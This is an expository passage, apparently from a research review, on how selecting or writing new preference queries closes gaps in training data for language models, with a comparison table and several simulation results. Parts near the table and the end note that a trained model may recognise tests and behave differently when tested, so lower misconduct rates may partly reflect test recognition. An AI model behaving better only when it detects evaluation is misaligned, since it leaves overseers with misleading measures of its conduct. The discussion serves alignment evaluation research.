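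The carefully built dilemmas explain only part of this. A simpler method that used the same specification with ordinary generated prompts reduced misconduct in the first set of tests to 11.6%. The training also contained no human judgements beyond the specification. Where the specification was ambiguous or didn't cover a case, the model learned from its own interpretation, which may not be what people would have chosen.

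### Which gaps each approach can reach

| Gap | Choosing among existing queries | Writing new queries |
|---|---|---|
| Few queries measure a difference that matters | Can close it, if the selection rule detects it | Can close it |
| No candidate query measures it | Cannot close it | Can close it, if someone or some model thinks of the case |
| Developers have the wrong model of how people answer | Cannot close it | Can help, if the new queries ask a different kind of question |
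| The trained model behaves differently when tested | Cannot close it | Can help only where the model doesn't recognise the test |

Even in the easiest case, a poor rule for choosing queries can create gaps in the data instead of filling them. In a simulation by Zhao and Jun, 40 of 100 pairs were close decisions that shared one direction of feature space. Always selecting the closest decision used most of the labels on that direction, left the others poorly measured, and performed far worse than random selection.

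The right queries also depend on the model. Lin and colleagues trained two copies of Gemma-2B on different examples and then gave both the same three sets of preference data. The set that worked best for one copy worked worst for the other. Developers therefore can't assume that queries selected for one model will fill the gaps in its successor.

When no candidate query measures a difference, somebody has to add one that does. Adding responses from other models helps if the prompts are adequate and only the range of responses is too narrow. It doesn't help if no prompt raises the issue, and most selection methods for language models use only the prompts they are given. A generator can write new prompts, but it starts from a list of values, subjects or threats, so its prompts may never cover a decision outside that list.

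If developers have the wrong model of how people answer, well-chosen queries only measure the labellers' mistakes more precisely. None of the simulated trials could reveal this problem, because the judge's preferences were defined as correct. In Asghari and colleagues' simulation, the answers also followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. To detect such errors, developers need queries with known answers, repeated questions, or labellers who can see information that the others could not.

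A model that behaves differently when tested is the hardest case. Generated dilemmas may be especially easy to recognise as tests, because they tend to be neater than real requests. The fall to 3.8% could therefore partly reflect better recognition of tests. Researchers could check this by repeating the tests with varied wording and settings, made to look like ordinary work.
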